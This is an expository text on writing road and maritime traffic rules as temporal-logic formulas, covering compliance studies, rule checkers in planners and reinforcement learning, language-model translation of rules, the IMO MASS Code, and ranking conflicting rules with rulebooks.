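Maierhofer and colleagues tested their motorway rules on more than 2,500 vehicles from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

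| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Stay within the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.9% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.2% |
| Do not impede the flow of traffic | 99.8% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not turn round or reverse | 100% |
| Leave a lane free for emergency vehicles in congestion | 100% |
| All of these rules | 36.6% |

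The three perfect scores show little about drivers, because nobody in the recordings stopped, turned round or had to make way for an ambulance. The low score for distance is more striking because the standard was lenient. With both vehicles at 30 m/s, the assumed values require a gap of only 11 metres. The assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds is more realistic for a computer than for a person, and a longer one would have lowered the score further.

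At most about 2 per cent of vehicles broke more than one rule, because the shares of violators for the individual rules add up to 65 per cent and 63 per cent of vehicles broke at least one. Tailgaters were rarely speeding, presumably because the car in front held them up. Each recording lasts only a few seconds, so the share of drivers who break some rule during a whole journey must be higher than 63 per cent.

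A later study, *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022), covers stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. It uses simulated traffic and recordings from two German intersections with traffic signs. Almost all the recorded vehicles gave way correctly. About 90 per cent complied with the stop-sign rule, but most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so complied automatically. The rate was lower among those that did pass one.

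Part of the reason is that the formula requires a vehicle to stand still for three seconds within one metre of the stop line before crossing it. The sign requires drivers to stop and give way, but the researchers chose the three-second minimum. Many drivers rolled slowly past the line or stopped just beyond it. Those who rolled through broke the law however it is read, but a driver who stopped properly for two seconds would also violate the formula. In the simulations, about 18 per cent of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. These vehicles behaved randomly, so the figure does not describe real drivers.

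### Checking automated driving

The same kind of formula can filter plans before a car acts on them. In *From Specifications to Behavior* (Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll, 2019), a planner lists possible manoeuvres for the next four seconds as sequences of positions, such as behind another car, to its right, then in front of it. The model checker NuSMV then tests each sequence against three rules from the Vienna Convention. A car must not overtake on the right except in congestion, must not overtake at a pedestrian crossing, and must stop for pedestrians who are using a crossing or about to use one.

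In a scene with one vehicle and a crossing, 83 of 139 possible manoeuvres complied. Each check took about 22 milliseconds per obstacle. Halving the time step produced 75,441 sequences for the same scene, and checking them all one by one would take about half an hour. The method therefore ranks the manoeuvres by cost first, so the planner can take the best few that comply.

The overtaking formula forbids a sequence that starts behind another car, moves to its right and ends in front of it, but it can miss an overtake that is split across plans. The planner makes a new plan every few moments, so one plan can move the car to the right lane and the next can pass from there, and each complies when checked alone. This is the problem of chained plans from the corridor example. Esterle and colleagues suggest including the car's past positions in the check.

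In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) tested a complete driving system, Baidu's Apollo, in simulation against Chinese traffic law. Of the 60 provisions they considered relevant, they could write 57 as formulas. The other three, such as a duty to obey the instructions of ferry staff, were too vague. Only 24 were testable, mainly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings and arrow-shaped traffic lights.

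Their program starts with random traffic scenes and changes them step by step, keeping those whose robustness comes closest to a violation. Apollo broke 14 of the laws, and 173 of the generated tests ended in accidents. In one scene with Apollo 6.0, the search found on average 25 of 82 possible kinds of violation, compared with about 21 for randomly generated tests. Because the program looks for failures, these numbers do not measure how often Apollo would break the law in ordinary traffic. The researchers also gave Apollo the true positions of all objects instead of camera data, so the tests did not cover perception errors.

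Some of the "violations" come from the translation into formulas. Article 38 of the Chinese regulations *allows* vehicles to pass on green, and to continue on yellow if they have already crossed the stop line. The formulas turn both permissions into duties by requiring the vehicle to be moving within two time steps if the way is clear. Sun and colleagues therefore list a car that waits at a green light among the violations, as a case of inefficient driving. Such a car may break a different rule, but it does not violate Article 38 as written. The other faults they found, such as racing through a yellow light and causing a crash, are much more serious.

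### Translation by language models

Writing formulas by hand is slow. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, call encoding a whole traffic code arduous and note that researchers often start with a small part, such as motorway driving. Language models could speed up the work if their translations were reliable.

An early test was *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024), which used 50 traffic rules from the StVO, the Vienna Convention and earlier research. GPT-4 received two worked examples and had to translate further rules into MTL. It got 72.9 per cent right when instructed to reason step by step, and 43.8 per cent without that instruction. Most errors were in the logical connectives, such as "and" in place of "or", and wrong predicates were the next most common. Every formula produced with the step-by-step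 instructions was grammatical, so a grammar check would have caught none of the errors in them.

The task was also easier than translating the law, because the researchers had already replaced some of the vague phrases. Where the StVO requires a speed at which the driver has constant control of the vehicle, their version requires a speed below the maximum limit. On an icy road, a car can be under the limit and still too fast for the driver to control, so even a perfect translation of the simplified sentence would be a wrong formula for the law.

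GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score probably understates what current models can do. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review of the field, still gives GPT-4's 72.9 per cent as the result for traffic rules. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) divides the translation of traffic rules into four stages and produces programs in Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

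*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) has a model select from a catalogue of formula patterns where possible, instead of writing each formula freely. On one benchmark, eight patterns could express 674 of the 678 reference formulas (99.4 per cent). This figure measures the catalogue's coverage, not the model's translation accuracy, and the researchers designed the catalogue after looking at the formulas. The benchmark is also not made up of traffic law. For deeply nested formulas, which no fixed catalogue covered, the researchers used a second method that builds the formula one level at a time.

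A better model would avoid many errors in turning rules into formulas. It could also suggest braking rates or look up court rulings, but where the law leaves a value open, there is no correct answer.

### A test with 398 criteria

Regulators can also test compliance without putting every rule into temporal logic. China presented one such method to a UN working group on automated vehicles in September 2025 (UNECE, *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*, 2025). The method comes from the Ministry of Public Security's Research Institute of Road Safety, which had found that automated vehicles followed traffic rules inconsistently during testing.

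The method divides driving into 12 core tasks, grouped under safety, operation and interaction with others. Testers use 398 criteria to judge whether a vehicle complies, in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. The vehicle must follow the same rules as human drivers within its operating domain, the conditions for which it is designed and approved. China uses the method in a pilot project for "Level 3" cars, which drive themselves in certain conditions but may prompt the driver to take over. The results should also inform future standards.

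Someone still had to decide what each criterion requires. The main advantage over a research group's formulas is that a body under the responsible ministry decided this, so manufacturers know which reading the testers will apply. A court could still read the law differently.

### Who can judge a formula?

Lawyers can catch many errors before anyone runs a check. Legal scholars from the University of Würzburg co-wrote the paper by Rizaldi and colleagues, and the same research centre advised on the intersection rules. Lawyers can judge the rewritten sentence, but numbers such as the one-metre zone at the stop line or the 0.3-second reaction time may appear only in a table of parameters. A useful review has to include those numbers and examples of what they permit.

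Test cases can show how a formula applies in practice. For the intersection rules, Maierhofer and colleagues built short scenes by hand, such as a car failing to give way at a priority sign, and checked that the formula flagged the correct vehicle. Lawyers can assess such scenes without reading logic. Borderline scenes, such as a two-second stop or a car that stays in the left lane after overtaking, are the most informative.

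Recorded traffic provides a rougher test of a formula. If nearly every driver breaks the formula, it is probably wrong, and Esterle and colleagues found errors in their predicates by running them on recordings. A violation rate of 37 per cent is harder to interpret, because the recordings alone are not enough to determine whether many drivers follow too closely or the formula is stricter than the law.

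The formula in a car's own planner can be stricter than the law, as long as every trajectory that satisfies the formula is also legal. An engineer who is unsure about the brakes can therefore choose the larger gap. However, an overcautious car may impede traffic, which § 3(2) StVO also forbids. The same strict formula would be an unfair test of blame after an accident, because drivers who had done nothing illegal would fail it.

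Only legislators, courts and the authorities they empower can interpret a traffic rule in a way that binds others. Maierhofer and colleagues explain that traffic rules are usually imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases with incomplete evidence. Courts then fill in details case by case, as they did with the 10 km/h for overtaking trucks, but they rule on past events and may never rule on the value an engineer needs. In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) leave the size of a "safe gap" open in their model of two British junction rules because it depends on matters such as the weather, the road and the brakes. A car still has to use some number. Until an authority sets one, a verdict that a car complied with § 4(1) should include the assumed braking rates and reaction time.

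## Rules that call for judgement: collision avoidance at sea

The German rule on following distance states a required result, that the driver behind must be able to stop, but gives no numbers. Some rules for ships leave even the result to judgement. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), a 1972 treaty, call for action "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", roughly the care and skill of experienced sailors. The wording is deliberately vague so that a trained officer can judge each case. A tanker takes far longer to turn than a ferry, and fog, shallow water or a crowd of fishing boats can make the usual manoeuvre dangerous. Anyone who writes a formula for such a rule has to make those judgements in advance for every case.

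### Who gives way

For two engine-driven ships in sight of each other and at risk of colliding, the duties depend on how they meet.

| Encounter | How the ships meet | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | On opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both turn right |
| Crossing | Their paths cross | The ship that has the other on its right |
| Overtaking | One comes up on the other from within a 135-degree arc around its stern | The overtaking ship, which may pass on either side |

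In a crossing or overtaking encounter, the ship that must keep clear is the *give-way vessel* and the other is the *stand-on vessel*. The give-way vessel must act early and change course or speed enough for the other crew to notice. The stand-on vessel must keep its course and speed so that the give-way vessel's crew can predict where it will be. The stand-on vessel may act once the give-way vessel is clearly not doing enough, and it must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. The treaty gives no distance or time for either of these points.

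Under Rule 2, following the other rules does not excuse a crew that neglects an ordinary precaution, and special circumstances may require the crew to depart from those rules to avoid immediate danger. A ship that holds its course into a collision it could have avoided has therefore not complied, even if it was the stand-on vessel.

### One crossing, two verdicts

Suppose an autonomous cargo ship, A, heads north at 8 m/s (about 15.5 knots). Ship B is 5,900 metres east and 5,620 metres north of A and heads west at the same speed. B is on A's right, so A must give way.

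If neither ship changes course or speed, B's position relative to A after t seconds is r + wt. Here r = (5900, 5620) is the relative position at the start and w = (−8, −8) is the relative velocity, because each second B moves 8 metres west and A moves 8 metres north. The distance between the ships is smallest at

t* = −(r · w) / |w|² = 92,160 / 128 = 720 seconds

At that moment the relative position is (5900 − 5760, 5620 − 5760) = (140, −140), a distance of about 198 metres. Sailors call this the *closest point of approach*. The distance is between the ships' centres, so it is far too small for ships 175 metres long.

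A's planner proposes to hold course for six minutes and then turn 40 degrees to the right. Assuming an instantaneous turn, the relative velocity becomes (−13.1, −6.1), and A passes 1.2 kilometres behind B. The manoeuvre clearly works, but whether A makes it in ample time depends on the limit. The table compares limits of five and seven minutes before the closest approach.

| Turn begins, before closest approach | Distance at that moment | Passing distance after the turn | Five-minute limit | Seven-minute limit |
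|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 4.8 km | 1.4 km | Complies | Complies |
| 6 minutes (the plan) | 4.1 km | 1.2 km | Complies | Violates |
| 5 minutes | 3.4 km | 1.0 km | Complies | Violates |
| 4 minutes | 2.7 km | 0.7 km | Violates | Violates |

Both limits are defensible. The shorter one is close to the formula that Krasowski and Althoff, in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*, published in 2021, the first version of these rules in temporal logic. With time limits in seconds, their crossing rule is:

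G((¬crossing ∧ G[10,60] crossing) → (F[0,120] turn_right ∧ F[60,180] ¬crossing))

The predicate *crossing* becomes true when the other ship is on the right, points to the left and could collide within 420 seconds. If that lasts for a minute, the ship has two minutes from the start of the encounter to turn at least 20 degrees to the right, and a further minute to end the encounter. The ship therefore has to turn about five minutes before the collision would happen. A stricter engineer could drop the two-minute allowance and require the turn as soon as the encounter begins, seven minutes before the collision.

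Krasowski and Althoff based their values on the treaty and expert knowledge. They calculate that two ships crossing at right angles at 15 knots would have to start the manoeuvre about 2.5 nautical miles (4.5 kilometres) apart, and concede that this may be too cautious near the shore. An officer would also consider how well A turns and what B's crew can see, neither of which is included in the formula.

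### What the formulas leave out

The treaty does not define "nearly opposite" courses by an angle. Researchers usually use 5 or 10 degrees, and Krasowski and Althoff chose 5. Suppose two equally fast ships are on a collision course, with headings 8 degrees away from exactly opposite. Each ship is then about 4 degrees off the other's bow. By the 2021 definitions this is not a head-on encounter, because 8 degrees is more than 5, and not a crossing, because the other ship is still within 5 degrees of straight ahead. Neither ship has a duty to turn, and only a separate formula on safe distance would detect the problem. With a limit of 10 degrees, both ships would have to turn right. Under the treaty, a crew in doubt about whether an encounter is head-on must assume that it is, but the head-on formula has no equivalent instruction.

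The formula for "safe speed" leaves out even more of the original rule. The treaty makes safe speed depend on visibility, traffic and the ship's ability to manoeuvre, among other things. The 2021 formula accepts any speed from zero to 20 m/s, about 39 knots. That is reasonable under the paper's assumptions of good visibility and open water, but the formula would also accept a ship at full speed in fog. The inequality in the collision test is also printed the wrong way round, so it would pick out only collisions at least 420 seconds away. This is presumably a typo, since the text beside it has the correct version.

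Krasowski and Althoff tested the formulas on position reports from more than 1,200 ships in three areas off the US coast in January 2019. On average, 98 per cent of the ships complied with all the formulas, compared with 37 per cent of the vehicles on German motorways. This does not necessarily mean that sailors are much more law-abiding, because ships on the open sea have room to stay apart and many may never have had to give way. When the researchers later searched the same month and areas for critical encounters, they found 49. The high compliance rate is therefore weak evidence that the limits match what officers regard as ample time.

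### Learning agents that cannot break the formulas

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, built the formulas into a planner. Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error, rewarding good outcomes. Here the agent steers a simulated 175-metre container ship by choosing among about fifty combinations of acceleration and turning rate. Before each choice, a checker removes every option that would break a formula. A stand-on vessel can only keep its course and speed. A give-way vessel can choose only turns from which the checker, searching at most 200 seconds ahead, finds a manoeuvre that clears the other ship.

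The researchers generated 2,000 critical encounters and used 70 per cent for training and the rest for testing. They trained ten agents of each type. The "rule reward" in the table is a penalty for risky positions near another ship, which is the usual way to teach such agents the rules.

| Agent | Reached its goal | Collided | Rule violations per voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule reward, no checker | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
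| Rule reward, no checker | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Rule reward and checker from the start | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |
| No rule reward, checker added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule reward, checker added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |

The rule reward alone made little difference to violations. Using the checker only after training prevented violations but roughly halved the success rate, probably because it forced the agents into situations they had seldom practised. On the 49 recorded encounters, the success rate fell much less, and the agents with the checker again had no collisions or violations.

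As in the Soteria experiments, there were no violations because the design rules them out. There were also no collisions in the simulations, but this has not been proved in general. The proof assumes open water, exact knowledge of the other ship's position and only two ships. With three ships, one may have to keep its course for one vessel and turn away from another, and the treaty does not specify which duty prevails. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, from October 2026, proposes a framework for encounters between many vessels.

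In emergencies, the rules again use open terms. The checker declares an emergency when the ship's present course could take it into any position the other ship could reach within three minutes. The ship must then minimise the risk of collision, but the treaty does not specify how. Krasowski and Althoff conclude that they cannot write a formal specification for this duty or verify that a manoeuvre meets it. They instead programmed the ship to steer behind the other ship, turn 90 degrees if the other ship is coming from ahead, or speed up if it is approaching from behind and acceleration alone will avoid a collision.

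The formulas also omit the middle stage of the stand-on rule, in which the ship *may* act because the other ship is not doing enough. Until the checker declares an emergency, it allows the stand-on vessel only to hold its course and speed. An officer who used the rule's permission to turn early would be acting lawfully but would break the formula.

### Tests in simulation and at sea

A test can measure how close a ship comes to breaking a formula without forcing it to comply. Torben and colleagues, whose study Krasowski and Althoff discuss, wrote collision rules in signal temporal logic, the graded version used for road vehicles, to test autonomous ships automatically in simulation. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the scores of encounters not yet simulated and the uncertainty of each estimate. For the next simulation, the tester can then choose an encounter where a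 violation is likely or the estimate is uncertain. As with following distance, the score depends on the limits in the formula. A's plan has a minute to spare under the five-minute limit but is a minute late under the seven-minute one.

Later work has kept this general form. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) searches for encounters in which the agent breaks a rule and trains the agent on them. Its three give-way formulas share one structure and differ mainly in their parameter values. *Staying on Spec* (2026) monitors the rules in real time and uses recorded data to predict the region the other vessel could reach. The prediction deals with uncertainty about the other vessel's movements, but not with uncertainty about what the rule means.

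Trials on real ships have also gone well. In Japan's MEGURI 2040 programme, five consortia ran a tourist boat, coastal container ships and large ferries on commercial routes. According to ClassNK's *Towards MASS social implementation* (2023), the ships sailed from berth to berth and automatically avoided other vessels, including working fishing boats. The crew on board supervised them throughout. Such trials show that the systems can get past real traffic, which simulations with one other ship cannot show. They are weaker evidence that the systems follow the collision rules, because a ship that turns later than any officer would accept may still avoid a collision.

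### Numbers, habits or a human

Researchers disagree about who or what should define the open terms. Krasowski and Althoff favour formulas with adjustable numbers. Many other planners express the rules as terms in a cost function or as virtual obstacles around other ships, which often makes it hard to tell how their designers interpreted the treaty. A captain or a court can at least see a limit of 420 seconds in a formula and object to it.

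Even when a rule's numbers are stated explicitly, they may have been chosen for the wrong reason. The values in the formulas have to fit together. For example, if the checker recognises an encounter too late, the ship will be in an emergency before it has finished giving way. Krasowski and Althoff tuned the values by hand to prevent this, and the time allowed for a manoeuvre is 60 seconds in the 2021 paper and 70 in the later one. These changes make the planner work, but they aren't evidence of what sailors or courts mean by "ample time".

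The numbers could instead come from what mariners do. Position records show when give-way ships turn, and an engineer could set the limit at the point by which most have turned. But 49 critical encounters in a month across three large areas is a small sample, and habits from the open ocean may not suit a busy strait. Common practice may also be poor. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 collisions in which violations of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor.

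The same review describes attempts to avoid a sharp limit with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. One method combines distance, speed and manoeuvrability into advice such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust", with a level of confidence. This suits an officer who wants advice. But a checker that must accept or reject a plan still needs a numerical cut-off at the end of the calculation.

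Language models might help with good seamanship, which often depends on recognising what an unusual scene means. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) explores using models that interpret images and text together to detect hazards and choose safety manoeuvres. Such a model might recognise a situation that nobody wrote a predicate for. But its judgement would also need checking, and there is no formula for good seamanship to check it against.

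The remaining option is to leave the decision to a person, which works only if that person has enough time. If the system alerts a remote operator when the crossing formula first applies, seven minutes before the closest approach, the operator has two minutes before the five-minute limit. Krasowski and Althoff allow an operator 60 seconds just to decide whether an encounter will persist.

For the give-way vessel, a strict number seems the best of these choices in open water. In the example, turning a minute earlier has little downside and satisfies both limits. The stand-on vessel can't ensure it complies by acting early, because acting too early breaks one duty and acting too late breaks another. The people on both ships would have to agree on a number for that rule, so an engineer working on one ship can't set it alone.

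### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, could supply it. In May 2026 its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more and invites governments to apply it to smaller ones where practicable.

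Under the code, autonomous ships should comply with the COLREGs and have no privilege over conventional ships. Decisions to change course or speed should be "timely" and within safe operating limits. Each action should be based on a risk assessment and should not create another situation with intolerable risk. The provisions on collision avoidance contain no distances, times or angles, so a regulator who applies them still has to interpret terms such as "timely".

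The code is more definite about people's roles. Every ship should have exactly one human master responsible for it at all times, on board or in a remote operations centre. If anyone is on board, the master should be there too. The navigation system should not use or change a voyage plan until the master has verified and approved it, and it should alert the master if conditions require a departure from the plan. Anyone who can control the ship's navigation should be able to override the system immediately, by means independent of it.

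Under the code, operators should also have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation before they take over. That phrase comes from the treaty, and neither text gives a number for it. A system could comply with a formula for the turn but wait until the last permissible minute to call for help, leaving the master no real chance to judge the turn.

A company and the authority of the country where its ship is registered agree on the criteria for evaluating the ship. The code's provisions on collision avoidance do not prevent two countries from accepting different limits for ships that will meet at sea. Data from real voyages could help establish common limits. IMO plans an "experience-building phase" to gather such evidence, but in May the working group ran out of time to discuss the phase's framework and left the task to the committee's December 2026 session, according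 to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 2030 as the target for adopting a mandatory code and January 2032 for its entry into force. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

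## Rules that conflict or admit exceptions

A ship that has to hold its course for one vessel and turn away from another cannot do both, however carefully an engineer has written each formula. Cars meet the same problem on ordinary roads. Suppose a lorry has broken down on a two-lane road with a solid centre line, and an automated car comes up behind it. The lorry stands partly on the verge, which leaves 2.2 metres between its side and the line. The car is 1.8 metres wide. Three rules apply:

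- Clearance: stay at least 1 metre from the lorry, or G(gap ≥ 1).
- Line: do not cross the solid line, or G ¬over_line.
- Traffic: do not hold up the road for more than a minute, or F[0,60] past_lorry.

The car can satisfy any two of these three rules, but not all three. Waiting behind the lorry holds up traffic, squeezing past inside the lane leaves too little clearance, and swinging out crosses the line. The car needs 2.8 metres to pass with proper clearance, and the lane has less than that beside the lorry.

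A lawyer who reviewed the formulas individually or in pairs would find nothing wrong with them. The conflict depends on where the lorry stopped, and another 60 centimetres of room would remove it. A checker that can only accept or reject plans rejects all three, and a car without an approved plan normally stops. The car therefore waits, which gives the traffic rule the lowest priority even though its engineers never chose that ranking.

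### Exceptions and stronger rules

The simplest remedy is to write the exception into the formula, as the German motorway rules did for vehicles that cut in:

G(over_line → (broken_down_ahead ∧ oncoming_clear))

If nothing is coming, the car can now swing out without breaking any of the three rules, and an ordinary model checker can confirm this. If the formula said "stationary" instead of "broken down", the car would also be allowed to overtake a queue at a red light. The formula also doesn't cover fallen trees, or police officers who tell the car to stay where it is.

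Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) write in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that listing every combination of rules that might conflict is cumbersome and often intractable. Checking only pairs is not enough, as the lorry example shows. Fifteen rules form 105 pairs and 455 triples, while 200 rules form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples.

Lawyers do not list every combination either. They apply general rules, and let a stronger rule override a weaker one when the two clash. *Defeasible logic* works in the same way: a rule's conclusion stands until a stronger rule defeats it. A program collects the rules whose conditions are true, looks for contradictory conclusions and drops the weaker one of each pair. Take three rules for the lorry, weakest first:

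1. If the centre line is solid, do not cross it.
2. If a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane and the road is clear, you may cross the line.
3. If a police officer signals you to wait, wait.

On an open road only rule 1 applies, and the car stays in its lane. When the lorry appears, rule 2 defeats rule 1. If an officer then raises a hand, rule 3 defeats rule 2. Each new fact reverses the conclusion without any change to the rules. This is impossible in ordinary logic, where adding a fact never removes a conclusion.

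The method needs the rules ranked by strength, and the law provides part of that ranking. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Prakken found several explicit priorities in the Dutch traffic regulations. Signs override general rules, temporary signs override permanent ones, and traffic lights override signs about giving way. Instructions from police officers and other authorised officials override both signs and rules. Where two speed limits conflict, the lower one applies. Two general legal principles settle many other cases: a specific rule overrides a general one, and an act of parliament overrides a lower regulation.

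Some conflicts remain, such as one in Dutch traffic law. Drivers who reverse, turn or change lanes must give way to all other traffic, which can contradict the ordinary priority rules. No statute said which duty came first, and the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that drivers making these special manoeuvres must give way.

The Dutch Road Traffic Act prohibits driving that endangers or impedes traffic, and Prakken reads this as an unwritten exception to the lower regulations whenever obeying them would cause danger or obstruction. This exception seems to let the car cross the line to pass the lorry. But Prakken also gives an almost identical manoeuvre, passing a stationary vehicle where drivers may not change lanes and nothing is coming, as an example of driving that is illegal but socially acceptable. Perhaps the exception does not apply because the lorry, and not the car waiting behind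 it, obstructs the road. Both readings are arguable, but a program has to use one of them.

Prakken concludes that rules should guide an automated car but not fully govern it, because social conventions and common sense sometimes override the law. He still wants a formal version of the law, including the priorities among its rules, even for a car that learns to drive from examples. Whether an action is lawful usually depends on how several rules rank against each other, so engineers cannot check the action against one rule at a time. A formal version would also let legislators check whether their priorities resolve every conflict.

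Defeasible logic can determine which duty gives way, but not how far the car may cross the line or which plan is best when every plan breaks a duty that still applies.

### Ranked rules and minimum violation

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations. For a speed limit, the score can be the time the car spends above it, optionally multiplied by the excess speed. A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with an order of priority.

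Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly. When the rules form a single line from most to least important, outcomes are ranked the way a dictionary orders words. The planner compares scores on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. It chooses the plan of *minimum violation*. The method doesn't rule out any outcome in advance, because a moving car has to do something even when all its options are bad.

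In the lorry example, suppose a recovery truck will take 20 minutes, the car must crawl to squeeze past, and swinging out means waiting for a gap in oncoming traffic. None of the plans causes a collision.

| Plan | Clearance: metres short of 1 m | Line: metres over it | Traffic: seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Squeeze past | 0.7 | 0 | 5 |
| Swing out | 0 | 0.6 | 10 |

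The scores stay the same under every ranking, but the choice does not:

| Ranking, most important first | Chosen plan |
|---|---|
| Clearance, line, traffic | Wait |
| Clearance, traffic, line | Swing out |
| Line, clearance, traffic | Wait |
| Line, traffic, clearance | Squeeze past |
| Traffic, clearance, line | Squeeze past |
| Traffic, line, clearance | Squeeze past |

In the second row, the clearance rule eliminates squeezing past, and swinging out then beats waiting, at 10 seconds versus 1,200. In the first row, the two lower rules are swapped, and waiting wins because swinging out crosses the line.

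The choice in the fifth row looks foolish because the car passes 30 centimetres from the lorry to save five seconds, although clearance ranks above the line. A strict ranking lets the smallest difference on a higher rule outweigh any difference on the rules below it. Halder and colleagues deal with this by sorting scores into steps. If every delay of up to 30 seconds counts as step 1, the two ways of passing tie on traffic, clearance decides between them, and the car swings out. This adds another set of numbers that somebody has to choose.

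Their own example is also a broken-down vehicle, with collisions ranked first, progress second and lane-keeping third. They compare five paths by their steps:

| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Keeps to its lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
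| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Steps also simplify the computation, as the last column shows. Each rule gets its own block of binary digits in a single number, which here is 32 times the collision step, plus 4 times the progress step, plus the lane step. The planner only has to minimise this number, and the lower rules can never add up to enough to outweigh a higher one.

Because "always" scores only the worst moment, a car that pulls half a metre over the line and comes straight back gets the same score as one that stays there. To tell the top two paths apart, Halder and colleagues also add the duration of a violation to its size, with a weight that sets how much duration counts.

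An older approach gives each formula a reward. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) find the plan with the highest total reward for the formulas it satisfies, using one search instead of trying every subset of formulas. With rewards of 5 for clearance and 3 each for line and traffic, waiting and swinging out tie at 8, and squeezing past gets 6. Two minor rules can together outweigh a major one, which the designer may not have intended. The rewards also ignore the degree of a violation, so a car a centimetre over the line loses as much as one wholly in the opposite lane.

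With all these methods, a plan can receive a favourable verdict and still break a rule. The verdict means only that the plan is the best of those the planner considered, by a ranking that someone chose. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses the phrase "formally justifiable violation", but the justification is only as good as the ranking. Halder and colleagues therefore turn to minimum violation only after their planner has looked for a plan that satisfies every rule and possibly tried to repair one that fails. If the planner has to break a rule on purpose, they recommend that a safety operator or an automatic verification system approve the manoeuvre, with an emergency manoeuvre ready in case of refusal. A vehicle stopped behind a stalled lorry has time to wait for approval, and the EU's regulation already lets a remote operator confirm a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary.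 A swerve at speed leaves no time for that, so the ranking has to be right beforehand.

### Who sets the order?

In one experiment by Censi and colleagues, a car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. At the permitted braking of 3.5 m/s², the car needs almost 13 metres to stop, so it will hit one of them. If the rules treat all collisions the same, the planner steers the car into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the vehicle there at a lower speed. If avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is driving against the traffic, at a higher speed.

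A company that pays for the crashes its cars cause has a reason to prefer the ranking based on fault, while the people inside the vehicles might prefer the slower impact. Censi and colleagues, who were engineers at such a company, argue that engineers should not make this choice. They want national or global regulations to set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate, and would leave the rest to manufacturers. Their own cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They considered every priority below human safety open to discussion.

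A rulebook does not have to rank every rule against every other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), which extends the method to uncertain outcomes, gives the example of two rules, one for the safety of property and one for the safety of animals, that may be left unranked against each other. A legislator could likewise rank the clearance and line rules below the traffic rule without ranking those two against each other. If delays are measured in steps, the car would then have to pass the lorry, and each manufacturer could decide how.

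The right order also varies with the situation. In *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenes for automated driving, progress may rank above the rules of the road for an ambulance on duty, allowing it to drive against traffic temporarily. The published rankings are only reference points, and an algorithm can reorder groups of rules to match the paths that people say they prefer. This is a sensible way to set priorities for comfort, but for legal duties it would replace the law with the preferences of the people who labelled the examples, who might favour crossing a solid line to avoid waiting behind a lorry.

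The Dutch regulations show that legislators can rank legal duties in a few short articles. Until they do, a manufacturer has to build its own ranking into the car, and the authority that approves the car should at least see that ranking and be able to object to it.

### Waymo in the construction zones

The robotaxi company Waymo has had to correct its cars' priorities after they were on the road. Its robotaxis began driving on freeways in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In six incidents on 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how the cars responded to closures.

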